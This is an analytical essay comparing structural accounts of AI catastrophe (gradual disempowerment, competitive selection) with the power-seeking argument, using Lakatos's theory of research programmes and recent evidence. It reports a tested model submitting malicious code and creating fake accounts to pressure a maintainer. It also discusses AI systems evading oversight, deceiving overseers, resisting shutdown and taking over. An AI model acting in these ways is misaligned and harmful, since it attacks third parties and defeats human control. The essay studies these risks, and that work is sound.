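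Kulveit and colleagues come closest to making all three claims. They write that individuals and institutions could cause gradual disempowerment just by following local incentives, and that a society could drift away from human interests even while each AI system meets its locally specified goals. The best supported of the three claims is that no AI system seeks power, because at each step somebody wants AI as a cheaper worker, a quicker official or a kinder companion.

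The claim about obedience gets weaker as their story goes on. By the end, almost all economic activity may serve goals that are irrelevant to people, and some AI systems may effectively own themselves, with no operator to disobey. People would first have to release these systems, and one commentator on the paper expects that people will, since systems that act without waiting for approval should outcompete those that wait. Intent alignment is a relation between a system and its operator, so it can't protect anybody once the system has no operator.

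Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent. It rates the entity responsible, which could be people, AI or both, as "variable", meaning that this dimension is not specific to the risk. These ratings support a similarly limited conclusion, since they fit an outcome that nobody planned and no single agent caused, though many agents may still have been at fault.

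### Whether the misaligned agent has only moved

Kulveit and colleagues apply "alignment" to societies as well as to AI systems. A critic could object that if a state or an economy can be misaligned, their account may still contain a misaligned agent, which is now an institution instead of a machine.

Some of their own descriptions invite this reply. They warn that states might become "totalitarian, self-serving entities" that pursue their own persistence and power, which is very close to what Carlsmith fears from AI systems. They also cite a 2021 paper by Leggett, who describes corporations as machines that enforce a single purpose. Leggett adds that where regulation is weak, the law can oblige a corporation to harm people if that serves its shareholders.

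Critch anticipated this view of RAAPs and offered an optional definition for readers who like it. Informally, a process could be called an agent if its boundary cuts across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out, so that it includes only part of what each of them does, and if it tends to keep working when somebody interferes with one of them. He advised readers not to use the definition, because treating RAAPs as agents would bring "more confusion than it's worth" in his post, though he thought it might lead to interesting research.

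The definition requires little, which causes some confusion. A market meets it, and so does the group walking to a restaurant, since the walk takes up part of each person's evening and continues if one of them wanders off. Carlsmith's first premise requires much more than this, because the system must make and carry out plans and understand what power over people would achieve. A market has no plans of its own. If a government is about to ration land, landowners will foresee this and lobby against it, but the market will not. States and large companies do make plans, and they often act early to protect themselves.

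The critic is therefore right about only some institutions. A state that put its own survival above its citizens would be a misaligned agent in a fairly ordinary sense, but an arms race, a culture or a market would not be, even if it did more damage.

Thorstad doubts that AI agents would lack all moral restraint, but a state could lose much of its own. That restraint comes largely from officials, soldiers and voters. If obedient machines replaced most of them, the state could become more like the indifferent power-seeker that Thorstad finds implausible in a single AI system. This is a conjecture, and the state's remaining leaders might have scruples of their own. But it suggests that treating the state, rather than an AI system, as the power-seeking agent could strengthen the argument for gradual disempowerment.

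It would not bring back Carlsmith's remedy, because aligning every AI system with a ministry would only help the ministry get its way. It also would not replace Critch's remedy for processes without plans. Someone who thinks of a market as an agent will look for its goals and try to change them, whereas Critch would redesign the rules for how its participants deal with one another, which economists call mechanism design.

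A broad enough use of "misaligned" would make the dispute trivial. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the word to AI companies whose goals conflict with those of the communities they affect. It also cites the journalist Karen Hao, who sees such losses of control as a design flaw in an ultra-competitive system. The scholar Kate Crawford, whom it cites too, suggests that how AI is currently built may be misaligned with the limits of the planet's resources. These may be fair criticisms, but if "misaligned" means only "bad for people", every disaster involves something misaligned and the word doesn't help explain any of them. It is more informative when it refers to something that has aims of its own and was supposed to serve somebody else's.

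### Competition that produces misaligned agents

In other accounts, the structure produces the misaligned agents. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will shape AI systems much as natural selection shapes animals.

1. Natural selection doesn't require genes. It requires variation among individuals, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these conditions.
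2. AI systems will meet them. Companies will adapt systems to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, copy successful rivals and drop what fails.
3. Some systems will operate under weaker constraints. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught, or to take the risk when the profit exceeds the fine. The less constrained system has more options, so it will generally do better.
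4. Other companies adopt whatever does best, so weak constraints spread. Deception, self-preservation and power-seeking spread too, wherever they help.
5. AI systems begin to design their successors. Generations that take people decades could take machines minutes, and the original designers' intentions soon count for little.
6. The most influential AI systems end up selfish, which for Hendrycks means that they tend to spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

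If this is right, it is not enough for some developers to build safe systems, because less scrupulous systems will displace them. A small calculation shows how fast that might happen. Suppose that 1% of AI systems follow the weaker rule and that in each generation they spread 2% faster than the rest. After n generations, the ratio of weakly constrained to strictly constrained systems is

(1 / 99) × 1.02^n

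The two kinds become equally common after about 232 generations. That takes 19 years if companies replace their systems every month, but less than eight months if they replace them every day. If inspectors removed 2% of the weakly constrained systems in each generation, their advantage would disappear, because 1.02 × 0.98 is almost exactly 1.

The outcome therefore depends on who does the selecting. Customers, courts and regulators are part of the environment in which AI systems compete, and they can select against dangerous systems as breeders select against vicious dogs. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition his argument relies on. He also points out that a system can spread by merely appearing useful, and buyers would have trouble selecting against that.

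He uses "selfish" for two different kinds of system. He says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly, even without intending to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also counts as selfish AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors. Obedient tools can be selfish in this sense, and the argument then describes another route to gradual disempowerment. A system that manipulates its overseers so that they never switch it off is selfish in a much stronger sense, and it is the kind of agent that Carlsmith describes. Competition would then explain only where such agents come from, as it does in Carlsmith's account.

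The weakly constrained systems in the third step also obey at first, since a company asked for an AI that avoids getting caught. They depart from human wishes later, and Hendrycks does not say when.

Christiano described a similar mixture in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", which *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting what they can measure, which could cause a slow catastrophe. Like competitive economies and ecosystems, training could also produce influence-seeking patterns of behaviour, which could eventually dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns.

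### Slow loss followed by sudden failure

David Duvenaud also expects the two kinds of danger to combine. In his interview with Wiblin, he said that in his "modal future", the one he considers most likely, people get some way into gradual disempowerment and then get alignment wrong, or a much faster takeover happens. He thinks conventional research on loss of control is still massively underfunded, and that work on aligning a whole civilisation is even more underfunded, though much harder to make progress on.

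The commentator who expected people to release AI systems from supervision puts the two dangers in a different order and calls them phases. In phase 1, people must solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose everything. If they succeed, they reach phase 2, in which AI outclasses them at essentially everything and they must find a stable arrangement that keeps them in control. They could instead try to plan a good future that they do not control, but the commentator thinks that would be very hard. On this view, solving alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

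The phases help separate the problems, but they suggest that one ends before the other begins. In the future Duvenaud considers most likely, the phases overlap. Companies and governments are already handing over work to AI while alignment remains unsolved, and a society that has handed over a great deal is in a worse position when an AI system turns out to be misaligned.

Suppose a powerful AI system has a 20% chance of turning against its operators. If people still run the power stations and the army, they fail to contain it one time in ten. If machines run both, people fail half the time. The risk of catastrophe is then 2% in the first society and 10% in the second. A misaligned agent causes every one of these catastrophes, so alignment would remove all of the second society's risk, but keeping people in those jobs would also remove four-fifths of it. These numbers are made up, but they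 show why the share of risk that belongs to "structure" has no single answer.

### When lost influence counts as existential

Carlsmith treats the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe as a separate premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which matches his premises to its own list of claims, also separates the two. The step is especially important for structural accounts, because people might be alive, comfortable and rich when they are disempowered.

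In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki count a loss as existential only if people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way back. People can have meaningful influence without supervising every action, but they must be able, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. Delegation, dependence or a temporary interruption of control is not enough for an existential loss.

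A country where AI systems draft every law has delegated a great deal, but it has not lost control if its parliament can still reject a draft, hire a rival system or end the arrangement. If nobody outside the system understands the law well enough to write an alternative, the country's people have little influence. Even then, the loss of influence is permanent only if nobody could realistically learn to write one, or if anyone who tried would be unable to put it into effect.

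The Sienickis therefore separate how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to avoid losing it forever. Neither figure alone shows that an irreversible loss has happened. A long period without recovery doesn't show this either, since people might still regain their influence later. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent has to say what would prevent recovery.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the best candidate for a barrier to recovery is an automated security force that can predict unrest and stop it before it puts any pressure on the government. The economic and cultural changes the paper describes wouldn't create such a barrier on their own. Kulveit and colleagues still regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they had chosen.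 By the Sienickis' standard, that loss would be existential only if people could never reverse it.

Some writers assume that disempowerment would be permanent instead of arguing for it. Jedlička gives the example of Krook (2025), who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy in which nobody challenges the AI systems that run society. Jedlička prefers an image from Roland's 2016 book *War and Technology*, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. On this view, people make two choices, first to invent the technology and then to adopt it. An argument for permanent disempowerment needs to explain why people could not later reverse that adoption.

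People may lose the ability to change course long before the harm is obvious. Nick Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks included a slow one, in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or its core values. He thought choices made soon might determine whether humanity ends up on that path, even if reaching the end took a very long time.

Rule by a few people is harder to classify, because the Sienickis don't specify how influence has to be distributed among people. Under their definition, it is unclear whether humanity has kept its influence if a dozen rulers can still steer civilisation.

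The Sienickis' definitions also affect how forecasters should add up the risk. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and let E be any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Let Q be the probability of avoiding all three if C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The flash war and the perfect storm belong to the first term. Critics can accept that such disasters are possible and still think the existential risk is small, because they expect survivors to recover and so put Q close to 1. Gradual disempowerment that never passes through a disaster belongs entirely to the second term. The Sienickis argue that anyone who leaves that term out must explicitly assume it is zero. A forecaster who estimates the risk only by multiplying the chance of a disaster by the chance of failing to recover has made that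 assumption.

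## What the accounts predict and what has been observed

Nobody can check an account of human extinction against past cases, but each account predicts what should happen in the years beforehand. If the power-seeking argument is right, AI systems should sometimes act against their operators, by deceiving them or evading restrictions, and do more harm as they become more capable. If the structural accounts are right, the systems should mostly comply, while people remove their own checks on them because checks are slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage to those that give it up.

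Many of these signs would also appear if AI were an ordinary technology that took over some tasks while people moved to others, as they did after earlier inventions. So there are three possibilities to compare.

| What to watch | Power-seeking argument | Structural accounts | Ordinary automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of AI systems | Some work against their operators, and do more harm as they improve | Mostly obedient | Mostly obedient, with faults that people fix |
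| Human oversight | People want to keep it, but systems evade it | People give it up to keep pace with rivals | People relax it where machines have proved reliable |
| Income | No particular pattern | Moves steadily from workers to owners, and later to companies that AI runs | Workers' share may fall, then settle |
| Institutions | Work normally until AI systems gain power over them | Respond less and less to people | Respond about as well as before |

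The table fits the production web and gradual disempowerment best. A flash war might give hardly any warning, because deterrence looks much the same the day before it fails as it did earlier. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm should appear as societies recovering more slowly or less completely from disruptions.

### Workers' share of income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The article says that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. That is slightly wrong, because the share was also below half in 1929, at 49.5%, according to the annual figures in the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Shares of gross domestic income*, so 2026 would be the first such year since 1929.

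It is tempting to set 49.6% beside the 60% in *Gradual Disempowerment* and conclude that workers have lost ten points. But the two figures measure different things. The official one counts only what employers pay their employees. The paper's figure comes from the Penn World Table, an international data set that also estimates what self-employed people earn by working. In FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, which reproduces that series, the share was 56.8% in 2023, and the official measure for the same year was 51.8%. So about five of the ten points come from the change of measure. If the Penn figure has since fallen by as much as the official one, it now stands at

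56.8 − (51.8 − 49.6) = 54.6%

The fall is real, but the paper also overstated how stable the share had been. It describes the share as "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century, while the Penn series declines from 64.9% in 1970 to 56.8% in 2023.

About three-quarters of the decline came before language models were a plausible cause. The official share fell from a peak of 58.4% in 1970 to 51.7% in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of that year. The recent drop of 2.3 points from the 2024 average is quick but has precedents. The share fell by 2.3 points between 2008 and 2010 and by 2.9 between 2020 and 2022, during the recoveries from a financial crisis and a pandemic.

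A third measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, was 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. GDN Online, which reported the figure, attributed the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributed at least part of the latest fall to AI adoption. Both explanations could be right, since they cover different periods, but the totals alone can't show how much AI contributed.

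Even if AI caused the whole recent drop, it would do little to separate the structural accounts from ordinary automation. Suppose someone gives the structural accounts a 20% chance of being right and ordinary automation the other 80%. A falling share was, say, 90% likely on the structural accounts and 60% likely on ordinary automation. After seeing the fall, this person should raise the 20% to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

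The probabilities are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similarly small change. The fall is even weaker evidence for or against the power-seeking argument, which would be just as likely to be true if wages were rising.

Where the money goes instead may be more informative. In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Long (2026) argues that a smaller share for workers does not mean a larger one for shareholders. Between the first quarters of 2015 and 2026, wages and salaries grew by 68%, dividends and interest paid out by 52%, and the profits that companies kept for reinvestment by 168%.

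Long offers these figures as reassurance, and they do show that most of the extra profit has not gone straight to shareholders, though it still belongs to them and raises the value of their shares. The figures are less reassuring for the gradual disempowerment argument, which concerns who directs the economy, because households do not direct reinvested profits by shopping. At present, human boards and managers decide how to invest that money. The figures would support the structural account much more strongly if software made those decisions and nobody with a stake in the company could change them.

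### Who does the research

AI companies are the natural place to look for people handing over important work to AI, because they have the best systems and face the strongest competition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share of research that AI does alongside two other measurements, how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company allocates computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, put "leads" in quotation marks, and an outside assessment suggests this caution was sensible.

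The evaluator METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. The speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

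Rapid delegation of this kind fits every column of the table. Carlsmith's argument and the structural accounts both assume that people will have strong incentives to use capable systems, and any company would welcome a tool that doubled its pace. The evidence about oversight is more useful for telling the accounts apart. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

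So rivalry between companies limited what the public could check, without any misaligned AI. This is a small example of the mechanism in the structural accounts, and a weak one, since companies have always guarded trade secrets. Anthropic also gave METR access, allowed it to say that redactions had occurred, and left it free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Pressure on oversight inside the company may matter more. The Decoder's coverage of a June 2026 Anthropic report describes human code review as the new bottleneck, and a company in a race has a reason to shorten its slowest step. Without a race, automation would still lead it to review less, but only as fast as the systems proved reliable. Anthropic's report describes a danger that combines the two accounts. If AI systems build their successors, faults in their goals that are rare at first could spread from one generation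 to the next while people understand them less and less, until nobody can control the systems.

### Systems that disobey and systems that please

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that, during its July 2026 test with cyber safeguards switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The power-seeking argument predicts this kind of behaviour, and an ordinary malfunction would not look like a campaign against someone in the system's way. The structural accounts don't depend on such incidents, but are compatible with them. A single test cannot show whether the harm grows with capability.

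Evidence for the structural accounts comes from conversations in which Claude gave people what they seemed to want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's consumer service for ones that risked distorting a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

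Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though the rate was considerably higher when people asked about relationships or lifestyle. The risk became more common over the period studied, and users gave the riskier conversations higher ratings. This last finding is the most relevant to the structural accounts, because a company that trained its models to maximise such ratings would be rewarding the behaviour, and a rival that refused might lose customers. Duvenaud, an author of both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the same argument about clickbait.

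The study measured the potential for harm, however, and did not track what happened to users. A change in who used Claude, or in what they asked about, could produce the same upward trend. Newspapers and television have flattered their audiences too, so the finding is also consistent with AI being an ordinary technology. And it concerns the judgement of individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment is a claim about economies and states, and people who took too much advice from chatbots could still vote their government out.

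The Gradual Disempowerment Index project aims to measure the larger process. If the index mainly counted the tasks that AI performs, it would rise just as fast under ordinary automation, so it would also have to measure whether institutions still change course when people want them to.

### People who push back

Companies, school authorities and legislatures have all restricted AI in 2026, which might seem to contradict the claim that competition prevents such restrictions. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had announced a two-week pause of some training in August. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a review before each wider release.

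The pause counts against the strongest structural claim, that competition keeps any company in a race from stopping. But it was a single delay of eleven days, which a leading company can absorb. The lasting restrictions are a better test, because if the claim is right, competition should gradually wear them down. The pause also fits the power-seeking argument, since OpenAI stopped because of something a model had done. Nobody has yet paused a training run over a structural harm such as a fall in workers' share of income.

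In September 2026 the two largest US school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, *Education Week* reported that month. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will stop investing in human skills once they expect machines to replace them, and these districts are trying to protect such skills. But a public school district does not go bankrupt if it adopts a technology late, so the restrictions show that people resist where competition is weak, which both sides would expect. Ordinary automation explains the bans equally well, since schools also restricted calculators and phones.

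State laws are harder to assess. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires annual independent audits from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state to do so.

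Duvenaud predicts that politicians will fail to keep their promises to protect jobs. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in August 2025, before any of the state laws took effect, he compared the situation with nuclear weapons, since nobody ever held a referendum on whether to build them. The laws do not refute him, because they deal with dangerous models and do nothing to keep people in work. If anything, they suggest that legislators find it easier to act on the dangers in Carlsmith's argument than on those in Duvenaud's. A law that kept many people in work and survived several years of competition from places without one would be evidence against his prediction.

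There is a risk that no amount of pushback could count as evidence against the structural accounts. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes citizens still voting and representatives still approving budgets while the real decisions move to AI systems that people don't understand. Governments focus on vivid crises, shift their analysts from prevention to emergency work, and lose the ability to make long-term decisions themselves. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. If people have ways to contest decisions and important problems get a minimum level of attention, this takes 25 to 35 years.

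Those numbers follow from the model's assumptions, which Sahoo did not fit to any observations. If elections, budgets and new safeguards are all compatible with disempowerment, their presence is not evidence for it either. The account can be tested only where it implies something observable, such as a steady loss of staff from the offices that forecast and prevent problems.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

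More useful evidence would come from situations in which the accounts lead to different results:

- **How people lost oversight.** Investigators could examine every case in which a company or agency found that it no longer controlled something its AI systems were doing. If the systems had evaded or disabled the checks, the case would support the power-seeking argument. If managers had removed the checks to keep up with a rival, even though the systems were still making serious mistakes, it would support the structural accounts. Ordinary automation predicts that managers mostly remove checks after the mistakes have become rare.
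- **Whether governments still respond.** Researchers could repeat Gilens and Page's comparison of policy with majority opinion in places that have automated their administration to different degrees. On the structural accounts, policy should follow public opinion less closely where officials have handed over more of their work, even if the AI systems do exactly as officials ask. They would have to allow for the possibility that unresponsive governments automate sooner.
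- **Whether people can take the work back.** A hospital, bank or ministry could periodically try to run an important function without AI for a few weeks. Under ordinary automation this would be expensive but possible. On the structural accounts it would become impossible over time, because the trained staff would have gone and customers would not wait, although the AI systems handed over the work without complaint. On the power-seeking argument, some systems would hide information or sabotage the attempt.

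The last of these tests separates all three possibilities at once and bears on whether a loss of control would be permanent. However, the organisations with the most to learn from it would be those under the most pressure from competitors, and so the least willing to try it.

In his interview, Duvenaud also predicts that if 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time, governments would find present levels of civil disobedience intolerable and restrict it. Unemployment is nowhere near that level, so today's restrictions on protest are little evidence for or against his prediction. If automation caused a large rise in unemployment and governments added no new restrictions, that would count against it.

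### Whether the structural accounts were a rescue

A sceptic could suspect that the lack of decisive evidence is no accident. Early writing on AI risk often described a machine that pursued a crude goal with no sense of what people meant. Language models turned out to be good at understanding instructions and usually tried to follow them. The sceptic's suspicion would be that people already committed to the idea of an AI catastrophe then kept predicting one, but no longer attributed it to a disobedient machine.

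The main ideas behind the structural accounts predate ChatGPT, which made compliant language models familiar in late 2022. Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch" in 2014, the same year as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to popularise the agent-centred argument. Alexander described a self-contained economy of machines in 2016. Christiano's "What failure looks like" and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's case for a structural perspective followed in 2019, and Critch and Krueger's report in 2020. Critch described the production web in 2021, the year Carlsmith set out his six premises. At that point, neither argument could have been a response to the other's public failure.

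*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Alexander's 2016 essay for the idea that AI systems might effectively own themselves, and Christiano's 2019 essay for the claim that AI labour would be too fast and complex for people to oversee. It takes the distinction between technology that helps workers and technology that replaces them from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who were writing in 2018 about income distribution, not rogue machines.

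The dates do not completely remove the suspicion. The early pieces describe competition and automation but are less definite about alignment, and Shah and Critch agreed that solving alignment would make the 2021 stories much less plausible. The 2025 paper gives the fullest defence of the strong claim that aligning individual systems is not enough even in principle, which is the claim a rescuer would need. But Critch and Krueger had come close to that claim in 2020, when they warned about what could follow success with one-to-one alignment.

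The ideas became prominent long after they were first proposed. *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in January 2025, a version reached a major machine learning conference in July, and 80,000 Hours recorded its interview with Duvenaud in August. Compliant models may well have helped, by making a catastrophe with obedient AI easier to take seriously. AI had also begun to do paid work on a large scale, which may have helped by providing a real example for the older arguments. The dates don't show how much each change contributed, because both happened over the same few years.

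How the proponents treated the older argument is better evidence. People trying to save a belief in catastrophe from a failed prediction would have reason to stop making that prediction, but Duvenaud and Critch did not stop. Duvenaud, who had led a team at Anthropic that tested models for misalignment, told Wiblin that he was still very worried about sudden loss of control. Critch still gave it a 35% chance in 2024. Some of their readers may have dropped the older worry for the newer one, and the publication dates of papers would not reveal it.

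## One research programme or two

Writers have used Lakatos's scheme to criticise the shifting definitions of artificial general intelligence, but apparently nobody has published a Lakatosian analysis of the structural accounts and the power-seeking argument. None of the people involved has declared a hard core, so any statement of what they hold fixed is a reconstruction, and another reader might reconstruct it differently.

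Reconstructing a research programme is difficult even in physics. Leslie Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, notes that Lakatos admitted historians could identify a hard core only with hindsight. Allan agrees with Feyerabend that historians also need clear rules to avoid choosing their material arbitrarily, but Allan offers none.

He also doubts that scientists protect a core simply by deciding to. In his view, Newton's followers kept the inverse-square law because changing it would have made gravity harder to understand. They could explain the law by geometry, since an influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. This suggests a rough way to find a core by removing a claim and seeing how much of the explanation is left.

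### Tests for sameness

Two bodies of work belong to the same programme if they give the same answers to four questions:

- **Hard core.** Which claims could their authors not give up without losing the explanation?
- **Negative heuristic.** Which claims do they refuse to blame when the evidence is disappointing?
- **Positive heuristic.** What do they work on next, and in what order?
- **Anomalies.** Which observations do they regard as problems for their theory?

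The last question matters because people in different programmes can react differently to the same measurement. In an example from Lakatos, the chemist William Prout claimed in 1815 that every pure element has a whole-number atomic weight. Jean Stas, who measured chlorine at 35.5, concluded in 1860 that the claim had no foundation. Prout's defenders thought the same figure might mean that chemists had not yet purified chlorine.

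Removing one claim at a time shows fairly clearly how the AI accounts differ. Carlsmith's argument fails if AI systems don't seek power in unintended ways, but Kulveit and colleagues could accept that and keep most of theirs. If competition gave employers and governments no reason to replace people, gradual disempowerment would lose its main mechanism, but Carlsmith could still say that people would deploy AI because it is useful.

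| Test | Power-seeking argument | Production web and gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core | Capable AI systems with unintended goals will tend to seek power over people | People keep control partly because others need them, and competition rewards replacing them |
| Response to disappointing evidence | A well-behaved model may be too weak to seek power, or may be hiding its aims | A company that holds back may have a lead to spare, or may give in later |
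| Next work | Better training, testing and monitoring of AI systems | Better rules between actors, and measures of human influence |
| Anomaly | Capable agents with faulty goals repeatedly pass up good chances to gain power | Firms in fierce competition go on paying for human control for many years |

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch suggested that some AI researchers may find it easiest to begin with the fastest scenarios, because machines make most of the decisions and a computer scientist can specify in technical terms what happens. Researchers could then see what changes when slower humans carry out some of the steps. People working on alignment tend to start instead with one system and one operator.

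### One programme with a broader core

The columns differ in every row, but both could belong to one programme with a more general core, such as the claim that AI could permanently end human control. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas offer the best candidate for such a core in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (2025). Douglas also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

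A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which an ongoing threat reduces someone's capacity to respond to it. A criminal gang can take over a city this way, by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police so that each gain makes the next one easier. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas distinguish three capacities that a spiral can damage: noticing a problem and working out what to do, carrying out the response, and acting together. The AI accounts fit this scheme quite well. Flattering advisers would damage people's reasoning, a misaligned system that seized computers and factories would make it harder to carry out a response, and an arms race would make it harder to act together. All these accounts must explain why people wouldn't simply stop a process that was going badly, and damage to these capacities would explain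 it.

Because the point of no return usually comes well before the worst harm, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas want researchers to focus less on how a catastrophe ends and more on detecting and containing problems early. They also want investment in humanity's general capacity to respond. These recommendations give people something to work on, which a shared fear of extinction would not.

The difficulty is that the idea covers so much. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas apply it to AI, but also to depression, cults and companies whose best employees leave. For Popper and Lakatos, the content of a theory lies in what it rules out, and very few catastrophes would conflict with this one. A flash war might, because it could be over before anyone's capacity had declined, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas make some allowance for the most extreme sudden takeovers. They also consider the objection that humanity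 may be too weak to see or control the big dangers. They reply that there would probably still be some process that people had under control in its early stages, but one could say that about nearly any disaster.

They admit that they have no tight argument that most existential risks are spirals, and that describing the risks this way does not necessarily help. Lakatos discusses a similar redescription in physics. Descartes's followers believed that one thing could move another only by pushing it. Newton's gravity acts at a distance, which was a problem for them, but they could reinterpret it as the push of some invisible medium. Lakatos would have counted this as progress if it had led to new facts, but it did not, so he called it a merely linguistic exercise. To pass the same test, the idea of a spiral would have to lead researchers to something they would otherwise have missed, such as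 a typical order in which people lose the three capacities.

A research programme can always be defined broadly enough to include every account. Lakatos was willing to regard the whole of science as one programme, whose supreme rule is to devise theories with more content than their predecessors. According to *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012), this programme has no hard core on his view. The same work defends an alternative in which science has something like a core, a general picture of the world that successive theories capture more and more accurately. A defender of the single programme could treat the permanent loss of human control as such a picture. But then the later accounts should be better versions of the earlier ones, and the perfect storm isn't a better version of the power-seeking argument, because it describes a different way for things to go wrong.

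### Two programmes under one label

The best evidence that there are two programmes is that they can lead to opposite advice about the same discovery. Suppose researchers established beyond reasonable doubt that an AI system was deeply aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that people should then let such systems take over many decisions, because humans are selfish, close-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing could be "a grave mistake". He dislikes Kulveit and colleagues' proposals largely because so many of them aim to keep AI from replacing people, which Kulveit and colleagues see as the source of the danger. On their view, the result that alignment researchers are working towards could speed up the loss of control.

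The two sides did not have to confront this at first. Lakatos observed that rival programmes usually start with different parts of a subject and contradict each other only as they expand. In his example, which simplifies the history, Newton's particle theory of light first dealt with refraction and Christiaan Huygens's wave theory with interference. Early work on power-seeking was mostly about an AI system and its makers, while Critch's stories were about companies and states. The conflict became explicit in 2021, when Christiano and Shulman asked Critch whether aligned AI would be enough.

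Critch also complained in 2021 that few researchers thought in technical terms about both existential risk from AI and agent-agnostic processes. A large and growing number of AI researchers studied such processes, training several agents together and examining the alliances, languages and tragedies of the commons that resulted. But among people concerned with existential risk, those who worked on them were mostly scholars in the humanities and social sciences. Critch welcomed "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and researchers at DeepMind, as a rare crossover. He remarked that one of the DeepMind authors, who had a strong background in this research, was not on the company's safety team.

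The remedies also require different skills. An engineer who can train a model to report its own mistakes may not know how to design a treaty or a competition law.

Some of the most prominent authors, including Duvenaud, work on both structural and agent-centred accounts of risk. Critch was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much to develop the agent-centred argument, and his biography lists both logical uncertainty and race dynamics among companies and nations as research interests.

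Lakatos saw a research programme as a series of theories, not a group of colleagues, and he criticised Thomas Kuhn for replacing the logic of science with the psychology of its community. The gap and the overlap between the two groups are therefore weak evidence of whether there is one programme or two, since one scientist can work on two programmes and groups who never meet can work on the same one. The conflict over what to do with aligned AI is better evidence.

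A harder problem for this view is that there may be more than two programmes. If firms stopped competing, the arguments for the production web and gradual disempowerment would be much weaker. But a flash war would remain possible as long as two states threatened each other, and Kasirzadeh's perfect storm could still follow from criminal attacks and public distrust. By the test that separates Critch's account from Carlsmith's, the flash war and perfect storm accounts are separate from Critch's as well.

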